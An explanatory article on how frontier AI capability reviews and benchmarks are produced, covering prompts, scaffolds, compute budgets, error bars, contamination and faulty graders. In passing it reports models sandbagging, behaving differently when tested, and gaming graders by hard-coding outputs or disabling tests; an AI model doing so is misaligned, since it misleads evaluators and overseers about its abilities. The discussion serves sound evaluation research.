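# How reviews of frontier AI measure what general-purpose systems can do

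## What capability reviews are and what they rest on

A capability review is a report in which experts use published evidence to describe what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do at a stated date. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. A United Nations panel, Stanford University and the UK's AI Security Institute also publish reviews. Many readers are officials who must make decisions about a technology they cannot inspect themselves.

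The reviews deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different settings. A program that drafts letters, debugs code and answers chemistry questions fits this definition, but a chess program does not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the term broadly. It includes models that predict the structure of proteins, because researchers can adapt them to related jobs, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. The report also distinguishes a model, which is the trained program itself, from a system, which is one or more models plus the software around them. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat window, web access and several models behind it. A test result applies to whichever of the two the tester examined.

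A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A model can leave the frontier without changing, because better ones come out.

### Ability, tendency and use

A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up to do it. The definition includes the conditions of that setup, which matter more than one might expect. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the model s1, without retraining, answered more mathematics and graduate science questions correctly when researchers let it compute for longer before replying.

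A system's capabilities, or what it can do, are distinct from its propensities, or what it tends to do, and from what people use it for. Diagnosing illness is a capability, and in some simulated settings AI systems do it more accurately than physicians, according to Bengio and colleagues. Propensities can change while capabilities stay the same. Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

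The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. The panel considers general-purpose AI suitable for administrative work in healthcare, but wants guardrails against its inadvertent use in clinical decisions. People still ask chatbots about their symptoms, so heavy use is poor evidence of capability. A high capability score also doesn't show how a system will behave once millions of people have it.

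Most of the evidence on capability comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any systematic assessment of a model or system, before or after its release.

### Who writes the reviews

The *International AI Safety Report* has come out in two editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates appeared between them, on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). According to IISD, a research institute that follows international policy, the countries at Bletchley gave the series its mandate and the UK Government commissioned the 2026 edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries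 and international organisations nominated advisers, though the writers had full discretion over the text. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them. The second edition narrows the scope to risks that arise at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered. It synthesises existing research, with evidence from before December 2025, and the writers ran no tests for it.

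The UN panel is newer and has a wider remit. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and limited it to non-military AI. Its 40 members released their Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Only a few pages of the Preliminary Report cover capabilities, since it also covers the economy, farming, education, human rights and child safety. Its capability figures also come from other people's measurements.

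Stanford's *AI Index* is a yearly statistical survey that the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI produces without a government commission. It covers investment, research output, policy and model performance, and much of its data comes from other sources. The UN panel takes its count of the notable AI models of 2025 from the 2026 edition: 59 from institutions in the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Such counts also depend on a judgement about which models are notable. The 2025 edition's count, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, covers models that Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, identified as notable on grounds such as a record benchmark result or a training cost above $1 million.

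The *Frontier AI Trends Report* differs from the other reviews because its publisher, the AI Security Institute, tests models itself, while reviewers who only gather results must wait for others to publish them. The Institute, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, first published the report in December 2025, drawing on its own evaluations. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to three years of testing frontier models in partnership with industry. The Institute recently found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

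The reviews are less independent of one another than they appear. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the AI Security Institute supplies part of that report's secretariat. Both documents use Epoch AI's data to chart benchmark progress, so when they give the same score, both figures may well come from a single measurement.

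### From a task to a claim about the world

Whoever does the testing, the route from a test to a judgement about AI has four steps:

1. Someone sets a task.
2. Someone scores the result.
3. A reader takes the score as a sign of an ability.
4. The reader takes the ability to predict performance in the world.

The first two steps establish how a model performed on a particular set of questions. Most of the serious disagreement over what AI can do is about the last two steps, which are inferences.

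GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that both the UN panel and Bengio and colleagues cite, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. This format leaves out much of the subject, including skills a working chemist needs, such as noticing when an instrument is giving false readings and deciding which problem deserves the next year of effort.

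The score is the share of questions that a model gets right. The United Nations panel puts the best result at 36% in 2023 (roughly 71 questions) and around 95% by mid-2026 (roughly 188). Blind guessing would get about 50 right, so the best 2023 result was only about 21 questions above chance. A score like this is about as reliable as evidence on AI gets as a record of what happened, provided that the test conditions, including computing time, are reported with it.

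The third step is to infer from "188 questions right" that a model is "able to reason about science at the level of a PhD". The panel in effect takes this step when it describes GPQA Diamond as a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Contamination can undermine it, because a model whose training data included the questions or their answers could recall the answers instead of reasoning. Bengio and colleagues add that multiple-choice formats often let a model reach the right option by a shortcut.

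These doubts are probably not enough to explain away a rise from 36% to 95%. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The problems were new and required written proofs, so the models could not rely on remembered answers or eliminate wrong options. This is evidence about mathematics, not chemistry, but it makes memory a much less likely explanation for the general trend.

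The fourth step is to infer from a model's ability to reason about science that it would be useful in a laboratory, or dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to make a weapon. This inference may fail even if the earlier steps were sound, because laboratory problems, unlike exam questions, often don't come with the information needed to solve them or have a single correct answer. It is also the step where an error matters most, since companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether a model is fit for release.

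A high test score is stronger evidence of capability than a low score is of safety. A model that solves a fresh problem has shown that it can solve problems of that sort, at least sometimes. A model that fails may lack the ability, but the tester may also have prompted it badly, or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues warn that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform some dangerous task.

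Other kinds of evidence skip some of these steps. In a trial where people do a job with and without an AI system, researchers observe the fourth step directly, though only for that job and those people. Records of real use show what happened in practice, but it is hard to separate what the system contributed from what its users did.

### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

The evaluation gap is the difference between a system's performance in tests and its performance in real conditions. Bengio and colleagues use the term loosely and count contaminated and outdated tests among its causes. It is clearer to keep those faults at the third step and the gap at the fourth, because the remedies differ. Better questions can repair a contaminated test, but they can't reveal what happens when tired or confused people bring a system problems that the test's designers never thought of.

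Bengio and colleagues cite a study of medical use across more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. They conclude that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. The same tests can also understate risk. The warm-sounding models made many more errors than a tester would expect from their benchmark scores, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed the harm.

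The evidence dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that are difficult to remove, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected in the meantime. The UN panel's version stresses the danger of waiting, since the evidence may arrive too late for the decision. The two-sided version in the *International AI Safety Report* states the problem better, because there is a dilemma only if acting early also carries risks.

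Results on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, show how little time there can be to plan. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported a study in which experts saw a 50% chance of models reaching 55% on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months later, the UN panel put the best score at 88% on a set of problems ranging from undergraduate to early postdoctoral level. A ministry that had planned around the 2030 forecast would have been off by about four years, even though benchmark scores are the easiest thing in the field to observe.

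Reviewers treat the gap and the dilemma as central because each makes the other worse. Testers can have a benchmark score within days of a model's release, but the score is a poor guide to what will happen in the world. Records of use and trials with people are better guides, but they take months or years, and by then developers have often replaced the model. Anyone who wants to warn in time has to rely on the evidence that is weakest at the fourth step.

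In 2025, pre-release tests could not rule out that some new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Several companies released the models with additional safeguards, without waiting to learn whether the danger was real. In July 2026, the UN panel said it still could not draw a confident conclusion about the extent of that danger.

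## How a benchmark score is produced

Setting a task and scoring the result are the most mechanical steps in judging AI, but they still involve many choices. An evaluator picks the questions, words the prompt, connects the model to tools, limits its computing time, decides how many tries it gets, scores the answers and averages the scores. Several of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

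### Questions, prompts and settings

Evaluators usually start from a published benchmark, though they don't always run all of it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults for models to fix, but OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of them because of technical difficulties, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. A model that scored 70% on those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have fixed.

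The prompt is the text given to the model. For GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, it contains only a short instruction, the question and four answer options. Epoch AI found that four testing programs word the instruction differently and have different default temperatures, from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each next word. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much, so the difference may be due to chance.

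Developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond now match independent runs, but in 2024 they sometimes differed. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings. A score reported without its settings can still mislead. Epoch AI's table of results up to September 2025 lists four GPQA Diamond scores for Claude Sonnet 4 (67%, 76%, 78% and 79%) without showing which settings produced each one.

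The connection to the model can also affect the score. Evaluators often reach a model over the internet through a host, a company that runs it. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, which then count as wrong answers. One host did not receive gpt-oss's reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user.

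### Tools and machines

In a question-and-answer test the model only has to reply, but in an agentic test it works through a task over many steps, running programs and reading the results. To do this it needs a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and act. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15.

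In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured an even larger effect on the same benchmark. They ran each combination of model and scaffold ten times. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, two open-weight coding models solved about the same share of the problems, 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 34.9% for Devstral-2. With a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote themselves, Devstral-2 solved about twice as many problems as DeepSWE-preview, 63.5% compared with 31.4%. Epoch AI recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out the most that frontier systems can do.

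A score also depends on the computing resources a model is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that changed only the resources, such as memory, available to a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the tightest ones. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score did not change significantly. Beyond that, the model could use approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. With little memory, the installation fails before they have written any of the solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. Anthropic advises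 scepticism about leads of under 3 points on such tests until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

### The computing budget

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses more computing power when it uses more tokens to plan, try approaches and check its work, and most tests stop a run at some limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised those limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The models could submit any number of answers, and when a run grew too long for a model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part.

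| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Difficult mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
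| HealthBench (hard set) | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps on tasks where the model can put it to use, such as by searching for another approach or testing its own work. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures from 1 million tokens instead of from the top of the usual range, and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests. Both descriptions are fair, but they would give a reader opposite impressions of how much the budget matters for software.

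### Marking the answers

For a multiple-choice test, a program searches the model's reply for the chosen letter and compares it with the answer key. The main risk is that the program misses a correct answer in an unexpected format. For a programming task, the evaluator runs the model's code against a set of tests. This is a much better check than reading the code, although it covers only the faults the test writers thought of.

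Essays, medical advice and other open-ended replies have no answer key. People can mark them, but slowly, so evaluators often use another language model instead. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to mark answers to Humanity's Last Exam and to HealthBench, for which physicians had written the marking criteria.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared model judges with the majority view of nine people on 50 replies about state institutions. Agreement ranged from 66% to 84%, depending on the judge, its prompt and its temperature. The people agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the disagreement reflects the difficulty of the question. In a second experiment, three model judges decided whether 141 replies were safe. Their disagreements about particular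 replies accounted for 44% of the variation in the results, while the wording of their prompt accounted for about 4%. An evaluator with a little money to spare would therefore do better to add a second judge before refining the prompt.

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators check model judges against human marks on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic marking can tempt evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

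### Telling a real gap from noise

The last step is usually to average the marks. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that score is √(p(1−p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool that the test's makers could have drawn on, so the standard error measures how much the score would typically shift with a different sample of the same size. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the model's true success rate about 95% of the time.

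For a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 points, so the range is roughly plus or minus 3 points. Two models that score 94% and 96% got 186 and 190 questions right. Because both scores carry an error, the margin on the difference between them is wider, at about 4.3 points. A 2-point lead falls well inside that margin, so rankings at the top of a table are unreliable when scores are this close. The rise from 36% to around 95% between 2023 and 2026 is many times larger than any such margin, so errors of this size don't cast doubt on the trend.

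Both models answered the same questions, though, so the evaluator can use a paired comparison, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This removes the noise from questions that both models find easy or both find hard. In the example, one model missed 12 questions and the other missed 8. If none of those misses overlap, the models split 20 questions by 12 to 8, which could easily be luck. If the higher-scoring model missed only questions that the other also missed, it won all four of the questions on which they differed. One model or the other would win all four by chance one time in eight, so even the most favourable pattern would not settle which model is better.

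Repeating the test helps with another source of noise, which is that a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from single runs of an unchanged set-up varied by 2.2 to 6 points across ten tries, enough to produce many of the 2- or 3-point improvements that developers report. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

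Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when evaluators compare models question by question, the variation in a model's answers between runs is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs therefore makes the comparison more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half must differ by 11 points before a simple comparison of totals is statistically significant. Either comparing question by question or averaging over runs lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

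However, repeating the questions cannot make up for a short test. Miller works through a case with 198 questions and two models that get about half of them right, using invented but plausible figures for the noise. The smallest gap an evaluator could detect four times out of five is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a 3-point gap that reliably would take nearly 1,000 questions, even if averaging had removed all the noise in the answers.

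The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the test provides less information than 9,622 independent questions would. When Miller allowed for this clustering, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that presents the same 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

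In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Enough repeated runs will measure the first almost exactly, but the second remains uncertain because the benchmark has only 198 questions. Using results from 22 models, NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in the first kind of accuracy but not in the second. Reviews nearly always need the second, because policy decisions don't depend on how models answer 198 particular questions.

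Even careful error bars usually leave out the uncertainty that comes from the evaluator's own choices. For MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test, Messing calculated a range that also accounted for the choice of prompt and of model under test, and it was more than twice as wide as the usual one. Adding questions does not reduce this uncertainty. Developers can also exploit it by trying many set-ups and publishing the best result.

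### One attempt or several

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or just under 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed is about six in a million. The same model's score on the same task can therefore be 30%, 97% or practically zero, depending on whether the benchmark reports the success rate per attempt, requires one success in ten, or requires all ten to succeed.

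Evaluators write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. To estimate pass@k, they run each task m times, count the successes, c, and calculate the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success. The formula is 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A task that a model solves in three runs out of ten has a pass@5 of 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

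A model can score 30% on a benchmark by having a 30% chance on every task, or by always solving three tasks in ten and never solving the rest. In the second case, extra attempts would gain nothing. Real results lie between the two. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on a single attempt with R2E-Gym. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%, respectively. Results for ten attempts therefore need to be measured directly, because a single-attempt score doesn't show how success varies across tasks.

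Scores on longer tasks seem especially erratic. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. In three runs with the same set-up, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one of them all three times. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the researchers reset the software to the same state before each run. They trace such differences to small early decisions, like which application to open first, that change what the agent does next.

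The average over single attempts suits a claim about what a user will typically get. Pass@k suits cases where someone can easily tell a good answer from bad ones, as with a computer-checked proof, or where one success is enough, as it may be for someone attacking a computer network. Pass^k suits an agent that pays invoices without supervision. Researchers at Princeton University, who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want evaluators to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy.

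Some tests make these figures less clear by letting a model resubmit within one run. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback on its earlier answers, and 25.2 points when the researchers told it whether each one was right. The higher figure is a poor guide to what someone with a hard history question can expect, because they don't get the feedback a programmer gets by running the code.

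The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if at least one succeeded. Using ten short attempts raised the average success rate across models from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, presumably because each attempt ended before the model had made much progress.

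### Elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and computing power. Without it, a benchmark score depends as much on the default settings as on the model.

Extra training can have a large effect on a score, but the measured effect can depend on the temperature. DeepSWE-preview is a version of an older model, Qwen3-32B, with further training for programming. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, at the temperatures that the developers recommend, Qwen3-32B scored 23.9% and DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4%. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B scored 22.3% and DeepSWE-preview scored 19.2%. An evaluator who had chosen zero for consistency would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

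It is debatable whether a score measured after further training still describes the same model. For an open-weight model, such a score probably should count, since anyone with the skill and money can do the training. Outsiders can train a closed model further only if the developer lets them.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score stops rising may end up with a prompt that works well only on the questions used to tune it. The *Best Practice* guidance therefore recommends three separate sets of questions: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It lists tuning on the questions used for the reported score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

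Adding computing power is the simplest way to raise a score. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving over the whole range, although past a certain point each tenfold increase gained less than the one before. In AISI's own set of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

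Newer models make better use of a large computing budget. AISI and Irregular, a security company, both found this on cyber tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues found it across a wider range of tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The newer models gained mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Using fewer tokens was a less reliable source of gains. A test that keeps the same small budget will therefore tend to understate progress, even though holding conditions fixed seems fair. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve against computing power and comparing generations of models at equal budgets over a wide range.

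### Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

Elicitation is the main reason a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. One working set-up shows that a model can do a task, but to show that it can't, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, scaffold, budget and round of training that anyone might try.

A success does not show ability if the model guessed a multiple-choice answer, remembered it from training, or found a loophole, such as switching off a test that its code failed. To guard against luck, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Even a sound success shows only that the model can do the task, perhaps rarely and at great expense.

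Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model may fail only for lack of tokens. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens, a generous limit by the standards of most benchmarks, would have recorded that no model could do it.

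A score that stops rising as the token budget grows is better evidence of a limit, but not proof. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. But when the researchers split a large budget into ten separate attempts, the share of cases with at least one reply that reached their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%, so the plateau applied only to one way of using the tokens. A larger budget also would not expose sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model).

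Low scores can still support narrower claims. If a model fails a task at a budget of a million tokens, over many runs and with several good scaffolds, it is reasonable to say that people who can afford only that much are unlikely to get the task done with it. That claim holds only for a limited time, because the price of computing falls.

In AISI's first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, within 100 million tokens. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise, so AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial control systems. By June 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both Cooling Tower and The Last Ones.

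## Why a score can misstate an ability

An evaluator can run a benchmark carefully, report every setting and still publish a score that misstates what the model can do. The model may have seen the answers in training, or the answer key may contain mistakes. The questions may cover much less than the benchmark's name implies. The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Repeated runs and error bars don't reveal these faults, because the faults are present in every run.

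### Contamination

Test questions and answers can get into a model's training data without anyone cheating. Developers train models on text from the web, and researchers put benchmarks on the web so that others can use them. People then discuss the questions on forums, translate them and copy them into other data sets. A developer who filters out exact copies will miss many of these versions. Some tests also draw on material that was already public. The software faults in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from public programming projects whose later versions include the repairs.

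Leaked answers inflate scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes how scores also become inflated more slowly when many developers spend years trying to beat one benchmark. They keep whichever methods happen to suit it, so scores rise faster than the ability does.

The usual way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. Several families of models showed signs of overfitting to the old ones, but the strongest models showed little sign of this.

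A test of everyday knowledge shows a much larger difference. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions about ordinary life, such as what young children usually eat as a snack, and published the questions with the answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) ran a competition on those questions and on unpublished sets for other countries and languages. The leading team in the short-answer contest combined GPT-5.2 with a document search. Its system scored 97.8% for Ethiopia and 100% for China on the published questions, but averaged 59.5% on the unpublished sets, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

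The new sets cover different places, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because GPT-4.1 got only 35.4% on the old Ethiopian questions in Amharic. Perfect scores are also suspicious because many of the questions have no single right answer. On average, only about three in five of the local people who supplied the answers gave the most common one. The organisers suspect that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on the published questions. The team's document search may also have found the answers online, which would inflate the score just as much.

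Rewriting old questions takes less work than collecting new ones. For example, a tester can change the numbers in a mathematics problem so that a memorized answer is wrong. But if the score falls, the model may have memorized the original answers or may be sensitive to wording, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a unique run of characters, to their files. Developers can then filter any document that contains it from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the test. Canaries don't help once someone copies the questions without the string.

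A stronger remedy is to keep the questions secret, and the United Nations panel notes that evaluators increasingly do so. But outside researchers can't check secret questions for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever holds them. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a closed model over the internet sends every question to its developer's computers. A reasonable compromise is to publish some questions and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can then inspect a sample, and a model that does much better on the published questions than on the secret ones has probably seen them before.

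### Faulty questions and graders

MMLU covers 57 subjects from law to virology. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had people recheck 5,700 of its questions and estimated that 6.5% of all the questions in the test contain errors. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors. The errors included wrong answer keys, unclear wording and questions with more than one right option. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore lose several points.

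Harder tests can have more errors in their answer keys. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The selection process probably contributed, because the makers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. A question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, since correct responses are marked wrong. Few reviewers know enough to catch such mistakes.

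A programming test can understate ability if it includes tasks that a competent solver cannot pass. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI paid 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They flagged 38% because the problem was described too vaguely, and 61% because the tests might reject a valid fix. OpenAI discarded 68% of the tasks. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33% of the cleaned one, so bad tasks seem to have hidden much of its ability.

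The cleaned version had faults too. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of those, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject working repairs, so a model that repaired everything properly could lose up to 16 points on the full benchmark. The audit also found that frontier models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task, for some problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that wrongly rejects every other solution. Faulty tests can therefore lower a score while memorization raises it, and the total doesn't show the size of either effect.

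Strict graders also push scores down. The short-answer contest on everyday knowledge used a program that reduces words to a basic form and looks for an exact match with an accepted answer. This works badly in languages where words take many forms. When one team had people mark its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the program had, according to Ousidhoum and colleagues. The organisers chose strict grading because a program that accepts similar meanings might mark "cake" as correct when people in the region eat croissants for breakfast. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the scoring.

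Other graders are too easy to satisfy. A model that must make a program pass its tests might write the expected outputs into the program or change the tests. Researchers call this specification gaming: the model meets the scoring rule without doing the task, which raises its score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models at low and high reasoning effort and reports a weak tendency for them to exploit the grader more often when they reason for longer, though the size of the effect varies a lot between models. Some of the gain from more computing may therefore come from exploiting the grader.

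Evaluators can find both kinds of fault by reading what the models did. They tend to look harder at failures, because wrongly failing a model reflects badly on the benchmark. But a model that exploits a loophole is scored as a success, so evaluators need to check a sample of successes too. It also helps to keep the grading tests where the model can't read or edit them, and to have people solve each task before release.

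### Narrow tests with broad names

Even a secret test with a perfect answer key can mislead if its name describes a broader ability than its questions measure. This form of poor construct validity usually leads to overstated claims about ability, because the score may be accurate while the description of it is too broad. For example, solving school word problems is evidence that a model can "reason" only to the extent that those problems represent reasoning.

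For their systematic review, Bean and colleagues began with about 46,000 papers from six leading conferences and ended with 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, how it chose its tasks and how it scored them. Nearly all had a weakness somewhere:

- About 78% defined the ability they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
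- More than a quarter chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain.
- Fewer than 10% used complete tasks from the real world.
- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark built from AIME problems doesn't measure how well a model handles awkward numbers.

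Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K fairly favorably in their review. Its makers wrote new problems, defined the task clearly and reported variation between runs. But solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, and the benchmark gives one score for all three. The reviewers consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but urge more caution in treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

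The review is better evidence about normal practice among researchers than about any of the famous benchmarks that matter most to capability reviews. It stops at 2024 and covers only certain conferences, so it leaves out GPQA, which appeared at a different conference, and Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in 2025. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tries to measure construct validity instead of leaving it to judgement, using two criteria from psychology. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give similar results, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on others. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities give different results. The second criterion is harder to satisfy with AI because newer models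 tend to be better at nearly everything. If mathematics scores rise along with history and poetry scores, the mathematics test may be measuring little more than how new and large the model is.

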